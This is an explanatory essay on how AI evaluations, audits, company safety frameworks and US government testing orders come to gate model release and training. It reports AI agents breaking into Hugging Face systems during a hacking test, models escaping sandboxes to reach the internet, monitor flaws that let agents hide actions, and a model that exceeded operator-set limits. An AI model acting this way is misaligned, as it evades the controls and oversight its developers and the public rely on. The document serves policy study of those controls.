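# Whether AI Evaluation and Audit Come to Control Deployment

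## What separates measuring an AI system from controlling its release

AI evaluation is the testing of an AI system to find out what it can do, what it tends to do, and what its makers can keep it from doing. Testers ask a model questions, give it tasks, and attack its safeguards, which are the measures that keep people from using the model for prohibited ends and keep the model from pursuing those ends itself. Testing produces information, and companies and governments sometimes act on it. A company may hold back a product because a score was too high, or a government may issue an emergency order based on a test finding, as happened with Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic.

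In an audit, someone outside the responsible team checks whether a company's claims, controls and practices are as the company states them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, distinguishes evaluation, which covers any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation running it, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. The audits it proposes include both. The difference matters for release because an evaluation may find that a model refuses 99 dangerous requests in 100 in the laboratory, but it takes an audit to establish that the company sells the model with the same refusals switched on.

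Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or inside the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues include internal use in their definition and point out that a system can cause harm even if no outside customer uses it.

### Who tests advanced models

Developers test their own models and publish some of the results in system cards. Government institutes also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examines advanced models but has no regulatory powers. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it added "Super Intelligence" to its name and changed its acronym to CAISSI. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year, about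 one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research depend on the developer for any access beyond the public product. They usually get it under a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

Private firms also build tests for governments to use. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which it developed in partnership with CAISI. FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that Scale had run about 30 advanced models on it and that the best reached roughly 67 per cent accuracy. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most scenarios. Before these results could settle whether any of the models should be on sale,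 somebody would have to decide which score is too high and what happens to a model that reaches it.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) concludes that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself bring authority over its design, its execution or the resources it depends on. It describes a 2025 joint exercise in which several governments' institutes tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no record shows that Kenya ran the models. By the same reasoning, though the paper does not go this far, a tester who chooses the questions, runs the test and publishes freely still has no say over the product unless a rule or an agreement provides one.

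### The five elements of a release gate

A release gate is a rule under which a test result determines whether deployment may begin or continue. Every gate has a test, a threshold, someone who makes the decision, a default rule, and some degree of legal force. It may also allow an appeal. Suppose a model called Corvid scores 62 out of 100 on a test of breaking into computer networks.

How a system is tested determines what its score measures. Suppose Corvid scores 62 with its safeguards off and 9 with them on. A rule about dangerous ability would use the 62, and a rule about what customers can get out of the product would use the 9. Whoever chooses the configuration therefore partly decides the outcome.

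The threshold is the result at which a stated consequence follows. Corvid passes with a ceiling of 70 and fails with a ceiling of 60. When measurement error leaves the true score uncertain, the outcome also depends on the burden of proof. Suppose the ceiling is 60 and repeated runs place Corvid's true score somewhere between 58 and 66. A rule that stops only models proven to exceed 60 lets Corvid through, because its true score could be as low as 58. A rule that admits only models proven to be below 60 keeps it out, because the score could be as high as 66.

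The decision-holder is the person or body entitled to act on the result, who may not be the one who measured it. A chief executive weighs the result against a launch date and a competitor's plans. A regulator weighs it against other concerns, including the prospect of blame. Where the rule leaves no discretion, the tester is effectively the decision-holder, because reporting a score of 62 instead of 59 determines whether the system can be released.

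The default rule determines what happens if nobody decides in time. Suppose a public office has 30 days to review Corvid and misses the deadline. Under one default, the company may start selling the model on day 31. Under the other, it must wait until the office approves the release. When an office is too understaffed to meet its deadlines, the default therefore determines whether a model can be released, whatever the staff think of it.

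Legal force ranges from a promise on a company's website, through a contract, to a statute with fines. It also includes the rules for appeal, which determine whether the company can contest the 62, who hears the challenge, and whether Corvid stays off the market in the meantime. If the company expects to replace the model within a year, a six-month appeal with sales suspended may cost it more than the penalty it is appealing.

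### From private result to prior approval

These elements can be combined into arrangements that range from pure information to full control. The value of 62 is the same in every row.

| Arrangement | Who can act on Corvid's 62 | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Private result | The developer and anyone else who has seen it | Corvid goes on sale |
| Published report | Customers, insurers, investors and legislators, each by their own means | Corvid goes on sale |
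| Self-imposed condition | The developer, under a rule it wrote and can rewrite | Depends on the wording of the rule |
| Stop power | An authority that can restrict or withdraw a product that needed no permission | Corvid stays on sale |
| Prior approval | An authority whose permission the developer must have before release | Corvid stays off the market |

A private test result can change a product even when the tester has no power to block its release. According to Brundage and colleagues, testing by UK AISI and CAISI before release turned up safety problems that developers then fixed. The developers did so by choice, and nothing in that account suggests that the institutes could have forced them. Publishing results lets people with other kinds of influence over developers act on them. A government department that buys only from developers with a credible audit sets a condition on its own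 purchases without regulating anyone, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write auditing requirements into procurement.

The widest gap in the table is between stop power and prior approval. An authority with stop power has to notice the problem, gather evidence and act while the product is in use. Under prior approval, which US law requires for new drugs, the company has to do the work and bear the cost of delay.

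Governments need not pass through these arrangements in order, and they can skip or reverse publication in particular. In June 2026 Hsiao, in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. By November the Associated Press was also reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), cited a White House official who said the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. If these accounts are right, CAISI's findings became less public in the same months that its staff moved closer to people with power to act. Critics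 told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the findings, while others thought the centre might gain prominence and money. Neither group could point to a release that a CAISI result had decided under the new arrangement.

### Three lines along which control can widen

Control over release can grow in authority, in timing and in scope, and growth along one line does not entail growth along the others.

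A tester or an office gains authority when it goes from advising to deciding. In Corvid's case, an institute that had only sent the company a memorandum about the 62 would gain authority if the company needed its signature to release the system.

Depending on its timing, a check can prevent a sale or lead to a withdrawal after release. A result from before release goes stale, because developers keep adjusting models and connecting them to new software. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions state explicit conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. In their proposal, the lapse serves honest reporting. If a law allowed sales only with a current audit, every substantial update would reopen the question of whether the model could be deployed.

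Scope is the range of activities that an evaluation result can stop. A rule may cover only public release, or also the company's own use of the model and its training. A rule that covers training is awkward to design because the tester has to work from an unfinished model or a forecast of the finished one.

The auditing proposal shows that evaluators can have a very wide scope without having authority over release. Its auditors would examine internal deployment, information security and how a company makes safety decisions. They would verify claims, judge the company against standards and report their findings. Brundage and colleagues state that auditing complements regulation rather than replacing it, and that it needs meaningful standards which companies have strong incentives to meet. An emergency order against a single model carries much more authority but covers far less.

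### Two expectations about where testing leads

Scholars who have studied other kinds of measurement give reasons to expect that AI tests will gain powers nobody planned for them. *The concept of function creep* (Koops 2021) defines function creep as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. A system's proper activity is what people set it up to do. The change is transformative because the system ends up doing something different in kind, and imperceptible because each step looked like a little more of the same. It is open to dispute because people never had the debate that a change in kind deserves. An AI test built for research would fit the definition if officials first consulted it, then expected it, and eventually treated a missing result as grounds for delay. An open vote by a legislature to require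 approval before release would not fit, however large the change.

Koops explains what function creep is and what people do when they accuse someone of it, but he does not claim that it happens to every system. An essay published by the AI Now Institute calls function creep the normal way in which algorithmic systems operate, rather than an exception, because they are technically easy to repurpose and politically entangled. Test suites are at least easy to repurpose, since the same questions can be used for a research paper and a licence application.

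Higgs, an economic historian, describes a different mechanism, which he calls the ratchet effect. In *Crisis and Leviathan*, Higgs (2012) argues that American federal power grew in spurts during wars and depressions and shrank only part of the way back afterwards, so the next spurt started from a higher level. Some of what remains is institutional. *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs, 2009) lists emergency agencies that stay open, emergency laws that stay in force and court rulings that stand as precedents. An agency's form can also be reused after its original purpose has ended, as when the Reconstruction Finance Corporation of the Depression followed the model of the earlier War Finance Corporation. In his view, the most important lasting change is in the public's ideas of what government may do.

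Higgs argues that a crisis alone is not enough to expand federal power, a condition that people who cite the ratchet tend to omit. In the depression of 1893–96, unemployment reached 18 per cent and men marched on Washington to demand relief, but President Cleveland refused them and federal power did not expand, because he and his allies believed in limited government. Higgs also grants that officials quickly dismantled much of the control apparatus of the Second World War. His theory predicts such a partial retreat, which makes it hard to refute. Only a full return to earlier attitudes, offices and statutes would count clearly against it, and attitudes are difficult to measure. Higgs regards most of the growth in federal power as harmful, but a reader who welcomes AI regulation can accept his account of the mechanism without sharing that judgment.

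In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Porter (1996) argues that officials come under pressure to adopt impersonal rules and numbers when their position is weak. Officials whom everyone trusts can rely on judgement, but those under attack give up their discretion to protect themselves from the charge of favouritism. His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers. Under a 1936 flood control act, the Corps had to find that a flood-control project's ratio of benefits to costs was greater than one before anyone could authorise it. In the terms used above, the ratio was the test and one was the threshold, and the Corps did the measuring even though it wanted to build the projects.

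At first the law changed little, because the congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and did not check the calculations closely. But electricity companies and railways that opposed the Corps came to the hearings and attacked its sampling methods, traffic forecasts and assumptions about interest rates. They won few of these disputes, but they made the agency's discretion very hard to defend. The Bureau of Reclamation, a rival agency, did more damage. Both agencies wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice between them depend on the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control, and the two agencies' methods gave different answers. The fight lasted more than a decade. Afterwards the Bureau of the Budget, and later the courts, pushed the agencies towards uniform methods, and academic economists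 increasingly took over the work.

A quarter of a century after his book *Trust in Numbers*, Porter described this as a story of distrust. The engineers had adopted the calculation reluctantly, but once they announced it as their standard, opponents could hold them to it in hearings and lawsuits, and they could not go back. AI companies that publish thresholds are in a somewhat similar position, though a private company can withdraw a promise more easily than an agency can ignore a statute. The history also comes from one field in one country, whose political system Porter describes as having unclear lines of power and overwhelming distrust.

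The contrary expectation is that audits will multiply without affecting decisions. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the best-known case for this view in *The Audit Society* (1997). Britain had extended audit from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could not observe so much work directly, so they examined each organisation's own systems of control, a practice Power called the control of control. Organisations learned to produce records that auditors could check. Power saw two ways for audit to go wrong. In decoupling, a compliance department satisfies the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, and the audit provides little besides reassurance. In colonisation, staff rearrange their work around whatever leaves a good record, so the audit does have effects, though perhaps not the ones its sponsors wanted.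 Scandals do not discredit auditing, because people usually respond to a failed audit by demanding more of it. Decoupling could happen quite easily at an AI company, where staff might sign a form for every threshold while the launch date stayed as executives had fixed it months before.

In *There is no such thing as audit society*, Maltby acknowledges how far Power's terms have spread but rejects his diagnosis of an audit society. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) responds to criticism about how the effects of audit persist and change. He models the audit trail as a formative process, which roughly means that keeping records for a checker shapes the people and organisations that keep them.

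Testing may also lose influence. CAISI's public reports stopped within a few months, and a company can delete a condition it wrote for itself. Higgs would ask what remained after the episode, and Power would ask whether anyone outside the compliance department had noticed the reports.

The two expectations predict different responses to a bad result. If tests are acquiring authority, the company delays the launch and its experts attack the test method, as the railways attacked the Corps's interest rates, because the result can now hold up a release. If audit is a ritual, the company amends its documents and launches on schedule. Several years in which every model passes would be weak evidence for either expectation, since a release requirement that nobody enforces can produce the same record.

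## Company thresholds that stop a release or a training run

Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework, in which they commit to testing their models for certain dangerous abilities and taking certain measures if they find them. Each company sets these conditions itself and also does the testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight companies whose policies include conditions for halting development, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and twelve whose policies cover how the company will revise them. These counts may predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

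### From a test result to a decision

Companies usually name a capability first and then set thresholds for it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capabilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to help build better models. Its thresholds are called High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if, given a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. These thresholds are written in words rather than numbers, so somebody has to judge whether a model's scores show that it can attack "many" systems.

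A company may still release a model that reaches a threshold, but it must first add safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires them before deployment for a model that reaches the High threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical. OpenAI may release the model only if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

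An internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates OpenAI's models and reports to the company's leadership and a safety committee of its board, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of three companies' frameworks. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that the overall level of risk does not rise, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

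Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons, and the higher one if it can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a team developing a new weapon would otherwise have to recruit. The third covers AI systems in sensitive positions that could plausibly commit sabotage and so raise the odds of a later catastrophe. A model crosses the fourth, on automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

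For each threshold, Anthropic states its own plan and, separately, what it thinks every advanced developer should do. The two can differ widely. For new biological weapons, Anthropic thinks a developer should show that even a well-funded attacker could neither trick the model into bypassing its safeguards nor steal it. It expects this to require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's own plan is to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

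Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They base it on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months rather than with each model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that oversees the company's public mission, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals' models already pose.

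Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without extra protection could pose a severe risk. Google DeepMind (2025) described an assessment that ends by explicitly determining whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the added levels but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement.

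| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Several domains, including a merged one for misalignment and AI research |
| Effect of reaching a threshold | The company follows its own plan and reports on the risk | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development too | The company carries out a response plan |
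| Decision-holder | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases also board and Trust | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils, on the 2025 text |
| Room for exceptions | Firm promises to delay apply only in two scenarios about competitors | Requirements may change if a rival releases without comparable safeguards | The company determines which risks are acceptable |

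### How GPT-6 Astra reached customers

OpenAI applied its Critical threshold for the first time in August 2026. On 6 August it concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This approach put the burden of proof on showing that Astra was safe. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, but let other work on it continue. It also monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

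The next three weeks of testing removed the doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of the host computer. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September.

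By then the company had also tested the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests in a set of attempts to get around its refusals, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the model would misbehave without a malicious user. It planted honeypots, bait targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned work, in the hardest tasks from an earlier hacking test. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypots in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did, which is reassuring if it did not recognise the bait as a test.

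OpenAI judged these safeguards sufficient and began the rollout on 3 September. It restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned wider access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary customers got a more restricted version. As Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, even when it was unrelated to security.

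The Critical finding delayed Astra and changed what most customers could do with it, but it did not keep the model off the market. The release depended on whether refusing 91.5 per cent of attacks was enough, and OpenAI alone decided that it was. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the framework in 2025 because its sections on safeguards generally leave out how sure the company must be that they work, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". The Astra release supports this criticism of the wording, but OpenAI still delayed its flagship model for several weeks when no fixed threshold required it to.

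### GPT-6.1 Astra and the test of behaviour

OpenAI did stop the release of its next model. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had given up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its operators had set on what it could do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back and said it does so when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, wording that leaves room for a later release.

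The GPT-6.1 decision was based on the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. OpenAI's reasoning about the first Astra explains why behaviour might block a release. A model that can break into well-defended systems could cause harm by itself, so the company counts good behaviour among the safeguards that a Critical model needs. On that reading, GPT-6.1 had failed the safeguards test on good behaviour, for which OpenAI had praised Astra a few weeks earlier.

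OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 in October, which indicates that its safety testing can stop a release. The strictness of its standard is harder to judge, because the public knows that the model strayed but not how often, or how much straying OpenAI would have tolerated. Without those two numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the company would make the same decision under more commercial pressure.

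### The gate moves to training

Holding back a release does not prevent harm that a model causes while the company is still training or testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped running its advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the work piece by piece and let some of it resume.

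OpenAI disclosed a later, longer stop in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August. It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

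OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. The threshold therefore explains only part of the pause, since the break-in was an accident. The company acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework, and it promised to write the rule after it had already stopped training.

When OpenAI's monitors detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule applies to training and testing that use tools as well as to finished products. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring requires extra computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of that used by the work it monitors.

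In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of tests it ran during the pause, in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environments. Some escaped their sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and cut off internet access before it restarted training.

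The restart therefore depended on a test, but OpenAI itself decided when it had passed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, reported flaws they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs. This finding matters more than a typical software bug because the 30-minute rule depends on the monitors to raise the alarm.

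By November OpenAI had divided a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and release to customers, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces this definition to industries where failures can be catastrophic. A reviewer judges whether the whole argument holds, including its assumptions about who will use the system and what will contain it, rather than whether a score crosses a threshold.

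A safety case suits a finished product better than a training run. A developer can test a model before releasing it, but before a training run it has to argue that a sandbox will contain a model whose abilities nobody has yet measured, and the September escapes show how easily such an argument can go wrong. The developer can state that uncertainty in a safety case, whereas a single score tends to hide it. But a safety case also leaves more to the reader's judgement, and at OpenAI the readers are the company's own reviewers, whose decisions, the company says, "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

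### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had already loosened its restrictions when OpenAI was extending its own to training. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the next threshold or the company had put the required safeguards in place and checked them. Anthropic described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and the commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

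Version 3.0 ended that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two scenarios. The first applies while Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, and the promise lapses when it no longer believes the lead is significant. The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a strong case that their models are safe, and Anthropic will wait until it can do the same. Both promises cover only models that cross the automated-research threshold. A model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon would call for strong protections under Anthropic's plan, but it would not trigger either promise.

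When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that two years of using the policy had taught it much about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The main reason given in the policy is a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while others press ahead, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

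Measurement had also become a problem. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the automated-research threshold then in force. It added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. A firm promise to stop at a threshold is uncomfortable for a company that finds it hard to tell whether a model has crossed it.

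Transformer, a publication about AI, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*, and Semafor reported in its headline that Anthropic had eased its restrictions "to avoid slowing development". These headlines reflect a serious objection. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when a pause is most likely to lose a company its lead. Anthropic kept the promise for when it is well ahead or when all other developers are being careful, but withdrew it for a close race with less careful rivals. Every other developer can use the same reasoning. If each company waits for strong evidence that the others are safe, all of them can continue even if they all sincerely want someone to pause.

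Anthropic can reply that a narrower promise it means to keep is worth more than one it expected to break. It also clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, though any company has that freedom with or without a policy. The policy now adds that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing. OpenAI's two pauses, of two weeks and eleven days, were too short to show that one developer can stop while others carry on without falling behind. Anthropic's argument is about a pause long enough for that to happen, which no company has tried.

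### Who can hold a company to its own rule

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto them. Some changes have tightened the policy. In April 2026, for example, the Trust gained the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

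Other changes show how a company can loosen its own rules when they become inconvenient. The first version of Anthropic's policy required it to evaluate its models every three months. Anthropic once finished three days late and reported the lapse itself, and the next version allowed six months. Its reason, that the shorter cycle led to rushed tests, is sensible. A regulator might well have agreed to the change, but Anthropic did not need a regulator's approval to make it.

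Staff may be the strongest check inside Anthropic. At least 200 employees must receive each Risk Report without redactions. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Outsiders have fewer ways to check the company. The Trust can request reviews, but these may stay private. Otherwise, Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. A separate check, roughly once a year, covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were good.

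The law puts some outside pressure on both companies, but they handle legal requirements separately from their own frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses statutory requirements in separate documents. This separation may let a company drop a voluntary commitment without affecting its legal duties.

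The remaining check is publicity. Anthropic has to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes, so it cannot quietly delete a promise. But people who object to a change can only complain, whereas the Army engineers Porter describes had to defend their standard in hearings and in court.

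## How voluntary government testing comes to act as permission

In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies at first, because the US government had asked it to. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI testing three weeks earlier, but the scheme it described was voluntary and did not exist yet. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but in practice the request had much the same effect as a condition in a licence.

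### From company promises to a reporting duty and back

Federal testing of AI models began with commitments that the Biden White House obtained from leading developers in 2023. The developers promised to test the safety and security of their systems before public release, as the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. According to the Associated Press, the companies also agreed to share details of their models with the new institute at the Commerce Department and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing.

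Biden made part of this mandatory that autumn with an executive order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Boak (2024), in *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests*, reported that developers of major systems would have to give the Commerce Department vital information, including their test results. However, they did not have to pass a test or wait for an answer before releasing a model.

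The duty lasted about a year. Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025, as Broadband Breakfast noted in *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. But its main role stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, and included making voluntary agreements with companies and evaluating their models.

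These agreements therefore outlasted the reporting duty. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the institute since the Biden years, and in May 2026 CAISI announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement down, according to a Wall Street Journal report published in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By then the administration was preparing its own arrangement, to be led by the security agencies.

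### What the order of 2 June 2026 asks for

The administration changed course because of models that could find and exploit many serious software flaws, above all Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Officials disagreed for weeks about how far to go. Tom's Hardware, in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, reported that an early, unsigned draft would have made government vetting compulsory, and that a later draft gave the government 90 days with each model. In May, Trump postponed signing the later draft. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the postponed draft nearly identical to the order he signed. If both accounts are right, cutting the 90 days to 30 was one of the few changes.

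The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that protects civilian government networks 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not mention CAISI, and the Commerce Department's only role is to be consulted, through the head of the standards institute to which CAISI belongs.

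A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The partners get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

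The 30 days in the order come before the first outside partners receive the model, though press accounts often shortened this to 30 days before release. Public release comes later, and the order doesn't specify when, so the public could wait much longer than a month for a covered model.

The order also sets no result at which a model fails. Reaching the threshold leads to a request for access, and the order gives officials no power to stop a model they find extremely dangerous. Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

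That denial gives developers limited protection. It limits what the section authorises, but another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used such a power in the same month to require Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newest models. The order also states that nobody can enforce it against the government in court. A developer whose model was still under review on day 31 could complain that the period had ended, but it could not sue under the order.

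Much also depends on the director of the NSA. The agencies must "determine the threshold", and the order assigns "such a determination" to the director, which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads it as both and objects that nobody outside could catch the director's mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, and that the government publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The order contains no such criteria, so a developer cannot tell in advance which customers officials will accept, and a rejected customer has no standard to appeal to.

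### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

Before any order existed, the administration had already tried to influence who could use a model. In April 2026 about 50 organisations had access to Mythos, and Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 more. The Hindustan Times reported in *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* that officials told the company they opposed this. An administration official confirmed the opposition to Lowenkron and Anderson (2026), in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*. Officials cited security, but some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the new users without slowing down the government's own use. The government was therefore advising Anthropic on which customers to accept while competing with them for computing power. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic had enlarged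 the programme by June, but not whether officials had dropped their objection.

Before GPT-5.6 launched, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to restrict the model to a small group of partners, according to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The article called this the first pre-emptive request of its kind to an American AI company. A day later, OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, and wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

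OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

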